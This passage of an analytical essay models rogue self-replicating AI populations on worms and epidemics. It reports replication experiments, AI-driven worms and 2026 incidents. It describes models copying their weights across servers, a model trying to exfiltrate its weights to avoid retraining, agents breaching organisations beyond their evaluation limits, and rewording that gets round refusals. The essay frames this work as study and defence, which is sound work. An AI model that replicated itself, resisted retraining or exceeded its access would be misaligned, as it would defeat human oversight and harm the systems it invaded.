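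The success rates also depend on whether refusals are counted. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of 124 runs and succeeded in 19 per cent of the rest, which is 7 per cent of all runs. But refusals are not a dependable safeguard, because Air and colleagues could often avoid them by rewording the task, and anyone with the weights can train a model to stop refusing.

### Copies that make further copies

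The Palisade team also tested whether a copy could make another copy. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 9 per cent of runs at a second server and 6 per cent at a third, again excluding refusals. The servers had different flaws, so the decline from 19 per cent at the first server does not necessarily mean that later copies worked less well.

In a separate demonstration, the researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to the United States, and the copies continued to Finland and then India, with no human help after the first prompt. Making the three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then stopped the experiment while the last copy was still working.

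Each agent received the address of its target, so the test skipped the step that Air and colleagues consider the likely main bottleneck, which is finding servers that have suitable GPUs, are reachable and are vulnerable. The servers also lacked a company's normal defences. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and said that sending 100 gigabytes for every new copy would be very conspicuous. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes another expert who makes the same objection about size.

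How noticeable the traffic is depends on the victim. A transfer of 119 gigabytes, the size of the larger Qwen model, would stand out in a dentist's office but not at a company that moves models between servers every day. Such companies are also the ones with GPUs. But GPUs are expensive, so someone may notice if they are running work nobody requested.

### Worms that run on stolen computers

A worm that relies on a language model can also infect machines too weak to run one. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built such a worm for *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026). It installs a model on infected machines that have a GPU. On weaker machines, such as household devices, it installs only the agent software, which sends its queries to an infected machine with a GPU.

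They released the worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines, each with common security weaknesses, and let it run for seven days. On average it broke into 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62 per cent of the network. It went through about five generations of copying, and seven at most. (The paper gives the share of the network it broke into as 73.8 per cent. That is 23.1 divided by the 31.3 weaknesses the worm identified; as a share of 33 machines it is 70 per cent.)

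The 20.4 machines are not equally important for persistence. An infected device without a model stops working as a host if every GPU machine it can reach is cleaned or switched off. Guan and colleagues are right that no single machine controls the worm, but a network with two infected GPU machines and eighteen dependent devices would be much easier to clear than one with twenty independent copies.

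The same experiment suggests how such a worm could outlast Conficker, which ran out of machines with the flaw it was written for. The AI-driven worm used published security notices to exploit three flaws that became public after its model's training had ended. Each new flaw can make patched machines vulnerable again, much as births supply measles with new susceptible children. Three flaws on a test network are too few to establish how often this would work elsewhere, but a single patch would protect less well against such a worm than it did against older ones.

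Anthropic published a test of AI self-replication on 12 October 2026 that focused on poorly secured household devices, such as smart ovens and unbranded Android TV boxes, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) could complete the individual steps of replication but struggled with the whole sequence.

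24 Chasa's *AI може да се научи да се разпространява без човешка намеса* also reports that fifteen TV boxes costing about $55 each could together run one model, and that a model with 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware. GLM-5.2, a much more capable model, reached all eight target devices in four of five attempts, in an environment with some of the protections removed by the researchers.

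In this last test, GLM-5.2 spread a different model, not itself. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026), a hostile commentary on the test, states that GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server throughout. If so, defenders could have ended the spread by switching off that one server, because the small model on the eight devices could not yet have repeated the process.

Anthropic expects small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the same rate. Anthropic competes with the companies that publish such models, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise their dangers. There are many possible hosts. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* mentions Kimwolf, an ordinary botnet that included more than 1.8 million Android devices.

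### Learning from earlier copies

Copies may also improve on their predecessors. 24 Chasa reports that in Anthropic's test, success on tasks rose from 45 per cent to between 61 and 84 per cent when new copies received records of what earlier ones had done. A population that passed on such records could become better at avoiding removal, as mosquito populations became resistant to DDT, though the test measured task success, not survival.

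*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) examines a more literal form of evolution, in which models copy and mutate their own weights or train their offspring. Small models improved through selection and adapted to narrow niches. Selection also lowered their mutation rates, and a model can reduce its own rate to zero, which may limit how far it evolves. Training offspring is still too difficult and resource-intensive for large models. Copying their existing files takes far fewer resources but produces no new variants by itself.

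Some replicators do not copy a model. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) studies malicious text that spreads through files read by AI agents. The agents are its hosts, and their underlying model does not change. Restarting an agent would not cure it if it then reread a file containing the text, so the files could act as a reservoir, like an infected USB stick.

### Would a model try this by itself?

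In every replication test that produced working copies, people wanted the copying to happen. Other experiments have examined whether models try to copy themselves without a direct instruction. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to move its weights elsewhere in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in a control condition. In another experiment, more than half of the models tested attempted to replicate under operational pressure. Researchers constructed these situations, and Transformer quotes AISI as finding no evidence yet of spontaneous attempts.

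A person who releases an AI-driven worm can instruct the model to copy itself rather than wait for it to do so unprompted. But every later copy still has to continue the copying, and one that refuses spreads no further, even if nobody removes it. At the third server in the Palisade chain, the model refused in 327 of 421 runs.

### What the 2026 incidents add

In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the evaluation scored them.

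OpenAI was running the agents in an evaluation, so it could stop them once it knew what they were doing. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. In the Palisade demonstration, three successive copies took less than three hours, so a week would have been ample time for the agents to set up copies elsewhere if they had been able and inclined to.

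Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). The disclosure came up to four months after the first breach, though Anthropic may have known for part of that time. Anthropic wrote in its assessment of the incidents that it had seen no sign of misalignment this severe in its audits before release and could not identify a single root cause. It has since added a test that gives the model a hacking exercise it can solve only by attacking something off limits.

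One of the models, Mythos 5, had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. In either incident, this package was the closest thing to something that could outlast the agent responsible. Switching off Mythos 5 would not delete the package from those systems, just as cutting off Conficker's operators left the worm in place. But the package was a conventional program, and running it did not copy Mythos 5.

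Neither METR's main findings nor Anthropic's disclosure describes copies of a model that kept themselves running outside the developer's hardware. The Financial Express article *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices* reports that Anthropic said in October, after both incidents, that no fully autonomous "rogue replicator" existed. O'Reilly had said in May that, as far as he knew, nobody had released a worm of this kind in the wild.

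The lack of known cases is only partly reassuring. The PlugX worm was far more widespread than researchers expected, and AI copies might not connect to any fixed address where defenders could count them. But an AI system uses far more computing power than PlugX, so a large population of copies should be harder to overlook.

### What a test of persistence would have to measure

Cybernews reports that Anthropic's researchers advise preparing for a world in which such replicators are "here to stay". Their experiments on household devices do not test that prediction. Starting a copy on a device takes hours or days, whereas persistence means keeping a population running for months while people clean machines, change passwords and replace equipment.

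*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) comes closer to such a test. In one scenario, an automated process periodically scales down the services an agent has deployed, to reclaim resources. This puts copies under repeated pressure, but less than real defenders would, since they would also search for copies on other machines and close the route by which they arrived.

A better test would measure how long copies survive against such defenders and how long each takes to produce another. Dividing the survival time by the copying time gives a rough effective reproduction number. If copies on household devices take five days to produce another and survive four days on average, the number is 0.8 and the population will die out. If they survive ten days, the number is 2 and the population will grow until it runs short of devices.

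At the second server in the Palisade chain, 10 of 114 runs produced a working copy, and at the third, 6 of 421 did, counting refusals as failures. To replace itself once, a copy would need about 11 attempts at the first of those rates or 70 at the second, and would have to find enough suitable targets before somebody shut it down. The researchers measured success on each attempt but not how many attempts a copy would get.

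The count should include only copies that can continue independently. For the worm that Guan and colleagues built, this would mean reporting GPU machines separately from the devices that depend on them. Blocking all new copying in some runs would also help. If the population then shrank much faster than before, new copies had been replacing losses, but if it shrank at the same rate, it was already dying out without replacing them.

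A test should also examine what happens after defenders remove every running copy. In some of the Palisade runs, the agent downloaded the Qwen weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine. Cleaning the infected servers doesn't remove the weights from Hugging Face. The harness and instructions are much smaller files, and someone might be able to start again from one forgotten backup of them.

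Finally, the test would need many runs on networks large enough that chance alone would be unlikely to wipe out the copies, with new machines joining and old ones leaving. If a population survived in all 15 runs, the true chance of its dying out could still be as high as 18 per cent (0.82¹⁵ is about 0.05). The runs would also have to last for months. In the earlier example of a million infected machines, the decline slowed sharply once mostly neglected machines were left. In a week-long test, a population could appear to be dying out when only the copies that were easiest to remove had gone.

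## What persistence would mean for a population of rogue AI systems

There is no known rogue AI population, so any account of how one would persist has to borrow from worms and diseases. How well the comparison works depends on what the AI system needs to run. Some copies would carry their own weights and need a machine with GPUs, while others would consist of little more than text. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a forum post from 2026, describes agents built with OpenClaw, a popular open-source program that lets a language model operate a computer. The instructions and notes that distinguish one of these agents from another take up about 50 kilobytes, less than a millionth the size of a large model's weights. The agent sends requests to a model that a company runs on its own machines. To copy itself, the agent only has to upload a few files to another server and start the program there.

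### Steady, shrinking and dormant populations

If people one day call rogue AI systems endemic, they could mean any of three things.

The copies might be replacing their losses. Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, supposes that a GPU costs $1 an hour to rent. A copy that earns more than its rent can pay for another copy, so the number of copies grows. He expects that number to level off eventually and compares the result to an endemic virus.

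Income could set that level, much as births do for measles. A copy that needs eight GPUs at Segerie's price costs about $70,000 a year. If such copies can earn a total of $7 million a year from work and fraud, that income can support 100 of them. When police shut down 50, the other 50 have twice as much income each and can pay for replacements. Cutting the total income to $700,000 would support only ten copies, which could easily die out by chance.

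Competition might reduce that income without any police work. According to one reply to Segerie, companies running AI agents legally will push the price of such work down towards the cost of computing. A rogue copy doing the same work would then have little money left to replace copies that defenders shut down. Competition would not stop copies that steal their computing power, since they pay no rent.

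Alternatively, the copies might still run but no longer reproduce, perhaps because a patch has closed the flaw they spread through. They should disappear faster than Conficker did, since running a GPU costs money and someone is billed for it. A population of 1,000 falls to one after about ten halvings. That takes 15 years at Conficker's half-life of 18 months, but only ten months if the half-life is one month. The last few copies would probably survive much longer than this, on machines whose owners don't check their bills.

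Finally, there might be no running copies for long periods, only stored weights or instructions that a person or another program starts up again.

| Situation | What defenders would see | What would end it | What would have little lasting effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies that replace their losses | A fairly steady number that recovers after each cleanup | Less income or hardware, or permanently faster removal | A one-off cleanup |
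| Orphaned copies | A decline, with no newly affected machines | Waiting, or removing the copies | Protecting more machines |
| Stored weights or instructions | Months without a running copy, then a new outbreak | Deleting every stored file, or making sure that restarted copies cannot spread | Removing only the running copies |

### How AI compares with smallpox

Smallpox could be eradicated largely because patients had a visible rash, the virus had no animal reservoir, one vaccine worked everywhere and governments agreed to use it. Rogue AI systems would only partly meet these conditions.

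**Visibility** would depend on the type of copy. A copy that runs a large model itself needs expensive hardware and a lot of electricity, which could make it easier to notice. An agent that uses a hosted model needs very little of either. *Personality Self-Replicators* points out that such an agent would look like any other web application that sends questions to a language model, unless it did obvious harm.

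According to the post, it will probably also be hard to tell unacceptable agents from acceptable ones. Suppose ten million authorised agents and 1,000 rogue ones are running, and a detector flags 99 per cent of the rogue agents and 0.1 per cent of the authorised ones. It would flag 990 rogue agents and 10,000 authorised ones. A hosting company that shut down everything on the list would cut off about ten legitimate customers for each rogue agent. Checking each case first would avoid this, but would be slow and expensive, as it is in the search for the last Guinea worms.

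The cause of even a very visible attack may be unclear. *Infinite Potential*, a report by the American policy research organisation RAND, describes an exercise in which participants played senior officials advising the US president on a global cyberattack. RAND waited about a week of game time before telling them that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. Participants identified attribution as a key need, though the delay was scripted and so is not evidence of how long attribution would take. OpenAI took about a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents in July 2026.

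AI most clearly fails the condition on **hiding places**. A model's weights can sit on a disconnected disk indefinitely, and nobody could search the world's computers for 50 kilobytes of text instructions. But a stored file does no harm until somebody runs it, and old instructions are useless without a model that can follow them. The reservoir is therefore dangerous only while suitable hosts exist, as with boot-sector viruses on old floppy disks.

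There is also no **removal tool that works everywhere**. The closest substitute is a flaw that every copy shares, such as the one that let French police make Retadup delete itself. *Personality Self-Replicators* suggests that most software written by AI agents probably has such flaws, though developers repair them quickly. Hosting companies have a simpler option, which is to switch off a rented server without breaking into it, but this doesn't affect copies on hardware they don't own.

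A tool that works on most copies could also make the rest harder to remove. One reader of *Personality Self-Replicators* compares this to antibiotic resistance and concludes that defenders should use a measure only if they are reasonably sure it will stop every replicator it targets. That seems too strict, since it would have ruled out spraying houses with DDT, which saved many lives before resistance spread. The post's writer replies that resistance would matter less while there were only a few replicators with little variation among them. The warning is most relevant to large, varied populations.

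**International agreement** would be harder to reach than it was for smallpox, which had no supporters. *Personality Self-Replicators* mentions a developer who wants to create and release self-replicating agents, and some governments or companies might find such agents useful. Segerie wants a nonproliferation treaty in place before AI systems can replicate and adapt by themselves. But only ten countries went ahead with the PlugX cleanup, even though that malware had no supporters.

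Defenders would also have less time to act against AI copies. Smallpox usually took about two weeks to pass from one person to the next, whereas each new copy in the Palisade demonstration took less than an hour on average.

### Finding the last copy

Suppose defenders search for 1,000 rogue copies and have a 1 per cent chance of missing each one. On average they would miss ten. If the misses are independent, the probability of finding every copy is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004 per cent. To have an even chance of finding them all, defenders would need to reduce the chance of missing each copy to about 1 in 1,400.

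If a second search has a 1 per cent chance of missing each survivor, independent of the first search, the probability of having found every copy rises to about 90 per cent. But whatever protected a copy from the first search, such as being in a country that refused to take part, would probably protect it from the second. The survivors may also be multiplying. If ten copies double in number every week, there will be more than 1,000 again within seven weeks.

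A good objection to this calculation is that copies of one model are not independent. They have the same weights and often the same software, so a method that finds or disables one may work on all of them. The table shows what happens if the 1,000 copies are divided into equal groups and defenders find either all of a group or none of it. Each copy still has a 1 per cent chance of being missed.

| Independent groups | Copies in each group | Chance of finding every copy |
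|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 99% |
| 10 | 100 | 90% |
| 100 | 10 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.004% |

The number of groups matters far more than the number of copies. Shared weaknesses concentrate the misses without reducing their average number, which is ten in every row. A search therefore usually finds every copy but occasionally leaves a large group untouched.

Even identical rogue copies would fall into different groups, because those on rented servers, private hardware and disconnected disks would need different removal methods. Similarly, Retadup's self-delete command could not reach infected USB sticks.

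The number of groups would probably also grow, because agents can edit their own instructions or switch to another model, and people modify the open models they download. Copies can also hold separate funds. Another reader of the 2026 post notes that if a parent agent divides its money among 100 offspring, a thief who empties one account leaves the other 99 agents running, unless the same trick works on them. These are reasons to act early, while most copies still share the same weaknesses.

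### When there is no operator to cut off

Defenders prevented most of the harm from Conficker while leaving it on millions of machines, because the worm did little without orders. Cutting off orders would not work against an AI system that can choose its next step by itself. Blocking a command server would remove one source of instructions, but the copies could keep working towards whatever goal they already had, even if they lost contact with their developer or the criminal who released them.

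Agents that use a hosted model are a partial exception. They may have no human operator, but they depend on a company to run the model, and that company can refuse to serve them. Without the model, an agent cannot even work out where to find another one. In this respect it is less capable than a Conficker bot, which could keep infecting other machines when cut off from its operators.

*Personality Self-Replicators* lists four ways to shut such agents down:

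- hosting companies can switch off their servers;
- model providers can refuse their requests;
- financial services can block their money;
- defenders can use security flaws in the software that runs them.

None of these is complete. An agent can change providers, so one company's refusal may only move it elsewhere, and the post's writer is unsure how hard it would be to shut down a cryptocurrency. In March 2026 the writer thought model providers were in a very strong position, because only a few companies had models good enough for long tasks and open models were well behind. GLM-5.2's results in Anthropic's October test suggest that this advantage may not last.

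Copies that have their own weights can run without a model provider's permission, but they need hardware, power and income. In the discussion of Segerie's post, Hjalmar Wijk, who co-wrote METR's 2024 analysis of rogue replication, estimated what it would take to run a very large model of about ten terabytes. He assumed 20 machines with eight GPUs each. At $1 per GPU per hour, those 160 GPUs would cost $1.4 million a year. At about 700 watts each, they would draw 112 kilowatts, roughly as much as 90 American homes.

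One installation can serve many agents, which makes this less of an obstacle. Wijk guessed that an installation might produce about 15,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second. That would be enough to run 300 agents at 50 tokens a second each, for less than $5,000 per agent per year. But switching off the installation would stop all 300. If a population uses expensive models, defenders should therefore count installations, just as they would count GPU machines in the worm that Guan and colleagues built.

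Smaller models avoid this dependence because they can run on ordinary hardware in many places, but so far they are less capable. A rogue population therefore has to trade capability against the number of places where it can run, and this tradeoff becomes easier as small models improve.

### Manageable nuisance or growing threat

Most people in these debates accept that a rogue population could last for a long time. They disagree about how much that would matter.

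Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who replied to Segerie in 2024, thinks the danger is overrated for systems of roughly human ability. He expects rogue copies to operate at the edges of society and spend much of their effort avoiding shutdown. To stay relevant, he argues, they would have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies' systems with far less computing power, and if they grew large enough to spend serious money, the police would notice. Ngo is more worried about the millions of AI systems that people will deliberately put to work on sensitive tasks, including AI research. He compares rogue copies to North Korea's weapons programme in a world where the United States and China are racing to build something much worse.

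Suppose the ability of the companies' best systems, on some measure, doubles every six months and that of the rogue systems doubles every year. After three years the companies' systems would be 64 times as capable as at the start and the rogue systems 8 times. The rogue systems would be far behind the best defenders, but a hospital whose computers had not changed in that time would be in more danger than at the start. Conficker still causes trouble in factories for the same reason. It doesn't need to keep up with the best defences because its victims have none of them.

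Segerie agrees that the first replicating systems would probably not be catastrophic and that people might well stop them. He worries about later ones that can hide, adapt and resist shutdown. He estimates a 60 per cent chance that such systems would start a gradual, irreversible loss of human control, based on his own judgement rather than a model or data. He argues that copies which avoid removal leave more descendants, so a lasting population will come to consist of systems that are good at preserving themselves.

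Ngo thinks this evolutionary argument is fairly weak, and Segerie conceded in reply that evolution is much slower than deliberate design. But Segerie still expected rogue systems to improve, because people who work on open models would keep making those models smaller, cheaper and better at acting independently, and rogue copies could use the results. This argument is stronger because it does not require rogue systems to do any research. They would lag somewhat behind published models, but would keep improving as long as people published better ones.

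*Personality Self-Replicators* adds that agents could combine both kinds of change. An agent can rewrite its instructions on purpose, and the versions that spread best will then become more common. Agents might also merge parts of their instructions or take on different roles. But the post points out that many evolutionary lineages die out, and it expects the first such agents to cause about as much trouble as computer viruses, through scams, phishing, spam and wasted computing power. In March 2026 it gave less than a 20 per cent chance of serious harm that year from agents replicating without human direction.

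One commenter is more optimistic and expects people to be glad to trade with most self-replicating agents, because theft and fraud are a small part of the economy. Selection might favour agents that nobody has a reason to remove. But it may only make them less harmful, as with the myxoma virus, which became milder but still killed most of the rabbits it infected. An agent that seems harmless could also become dangerous if somebody gives it a better model.

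Much of the disagreement depends on whether AI companies keep improving their systems. If they do, Ngo's argument that rogue copies will fall behind is convincing. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, worries about what happens if governments and companies decide to slow down because AI has become too dangerous. Rogue copies would not join the slowdown, and he guessed that powerful ones might make it about 20 per cent less likely to work. Ngo replied that governments able to coordinate such a slowdown could also severely restrict rogue copies. They probably could, but it would be much harder to find every rogue copy than to watch a few large companies with staff and known addresses, which is all a slowdown requires.

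Wijk takes a position in between. He thinks it might be difficult to shut down human-level rogue AI systems completely, even with a concerted effort, and notes that governments have rarely managed to eliminate insurgencies or hacker networks. But he thinks the world could keep rogue systems away from most of the GPU supply. They would need further abilities or far more resources to do great damage. METR's priorities seem to reflect a similar view. According to Pulse Augur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, a summary written by a language model, METR judged that authorities probably could not shut down hidden clusters of rogue AI, but gave a specific test for this threat a lower priority than tests of general autonomy.

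This middle position is the best supported. It fits the record of botnets, which defenders often limit but seldom remove entirely. But botnets have never been able to look for a new way to spread when an old one closes, so their record is of little use in predicting how long limits on rogue AI systems would hold.

### Nuclear pulses, internet shutdowns and hunter programs

If containment failed badly, governments might consider much more drastic measures. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines three for RAND. He assumes that a rogue AI has spread, or is about to spread, around the world and imminently threatens humanity or the US government. He considers only measures that the United States could conceivably take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect.

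The most extreme option is to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. A strong pulse covers only about 100,000 square kilometres, so reaching a tenth of the world's land would take around 150 explosions, with gaps between them for the atmosphere to recover. Ordinary buildings weaken the pulse, and a windowless building with metal siding cuts it about tenfold. Data centres might therefore survive while the power grid failed. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

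Vermeer concludes that this may not be a viable option. It would also work poorly against a replicator that can survive on a disk, since the AI could return from backups while people were still without power.

An internet shutdown would aim to stop copies from spreading and coordinating. Vermeer considers three ways to do it.

| Target | What the United States would need | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
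| The system that routes traffic between networks | Control of nearly all the largest network providers at once | Most are probably outside the United States |
| The system that translates domain names into addresses | Control of the 12 organisations that run the 13 root servers, nine of them American | Stored records would keep it working for about a day, and a capable AI might not need it |
| Cables and exchange points | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites | More than 1,000 exchange points, over 600 active or planned undersea cables, and many private links |

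Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchange points and some important cables would probably disrupt most traffic but would not cut every connection. All three approaches would also seriously harm people who depend on the internet for payments, emergency services and much else.

Vermeer stresses that even a complete shutdown of the internet would contain the AI without eradicating it, and that people would then have to organise its removal offline. Conficker has kept spreading inside isolated factory networks for years. Isolation would help more if each cut-off group of copies were small enough to die out by chance or run out of money, because no other group could restart it. Large groups with their own power and hardware could wait for the connection to return.

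The third option is to use other AI systems. Vermeer describes two types, both speculative. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would look for rogue copies and remove them. The hunters would have an advantage because the owners of large data centres would willingly host them, whereas the rogue AI would have to fight for resources. But a hunter under tight human control may be too limited to win, and a more independent one might itself go rogue.

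Digital vermin would also replicate, so defenders would face the last-copy problem with them too. Vermeer would ideally include a kill switch, but he notes that the rogue AI might find and exploit it, and that planners in a crisis might do without one. Replicators released as a defence can become harmful. For example, the weakened virus in the oral polio vaccine has sometimes regained the ability to paralyse as it spread. A program designed to spread and change itself to keep up with a rogue AI could be harder to predict than a vaccine.

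Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but he concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable, so governments should plan together before a crisis and focus mainly on preventing one. His argument is sound for the catastrophe he describes. It applies less well to a small, lasting population that runs scams, since no government would shut down the internet to stop scams. Local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre or isolating a network, would probably be the main defence against such a population, but Vermeer deliberately leaves them out.

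### Weights that nobody can recall

Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and pass them on. The company can remove its own copy and change the licence, but it cannot delete the files on other people's disks. For this reason, Segerie expects the original files of a self-replicating open model to be impossible to remove. With 100,000 downloads and a 1 per cent chance of missing each, the probability of finding every file is effectively zero. Shared weaknesses are little help here, because a file on a disconnected disk doesn't respond to anything.

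Stored weights may become more or less dangerous with age. Defenders fix the flaws covered in an old model's training data, although a model that can read new security notices may find others. Hardware also gets cheaper. If the cost of running a model halved every two years, a copy that costs $70,000 a year now would cost about $2,200 a year in ten years. More people could then afford to restart it, and fewer people would notice the expense.

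Most of the financial gain from eradicating smallpox came from being able to stop vaccinating. If anyone can restart a rogue AI from a stored file, defenders cannot safely stop their efforts even when no copy is running. Reaching zero running copies would therefore be elimination, as with measles, rather than eradication. Spending huge sums to find the last running copy would then make little sense, unless that copy was especially dangerous.

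A better aim would be to keep the effective reproduction number (R), the average number of new copies each copy produces, well below 1, so that restarted copies die out without anyone having to find every file. When R is below 1, one restarted copy leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) copies in total, including itself. That is 20 copies if R is 0.95 and 2 if R is 0.5. If people restarted the model 50 times a year, lowering R from 0.95 to 0.5 would cut the yearly total from 1,000 copies to 100, so defenders would gain a great deal from reducing R further even after it had fallen below 1.

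*Personality Self-Replicators* recommends that hosting companies, model providers and financial services prepare to detect and block rogue agents. Much of this work would be useful anyway, because ordinary botnets and fraudsters also need servers and money. Managing rogue agents permanently would therefore cost less than managing a threat that needed separate defences. But people may lose interest during quiet years, as happened with malaria in Sri Lanka, and the reproduction number may rise above 1 again.

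A rogue model can still be eradicated if its weights have never been published. If a few copies escape from a company that still controls the original, and investigators know where the copies went, they may be able to delete them all before anyone makes a backup. Health authorities ended SARS in much the same way, while its chains of infection were still few enough to trace. If the copies can reproduce within an hour, investigators might have only a few days.
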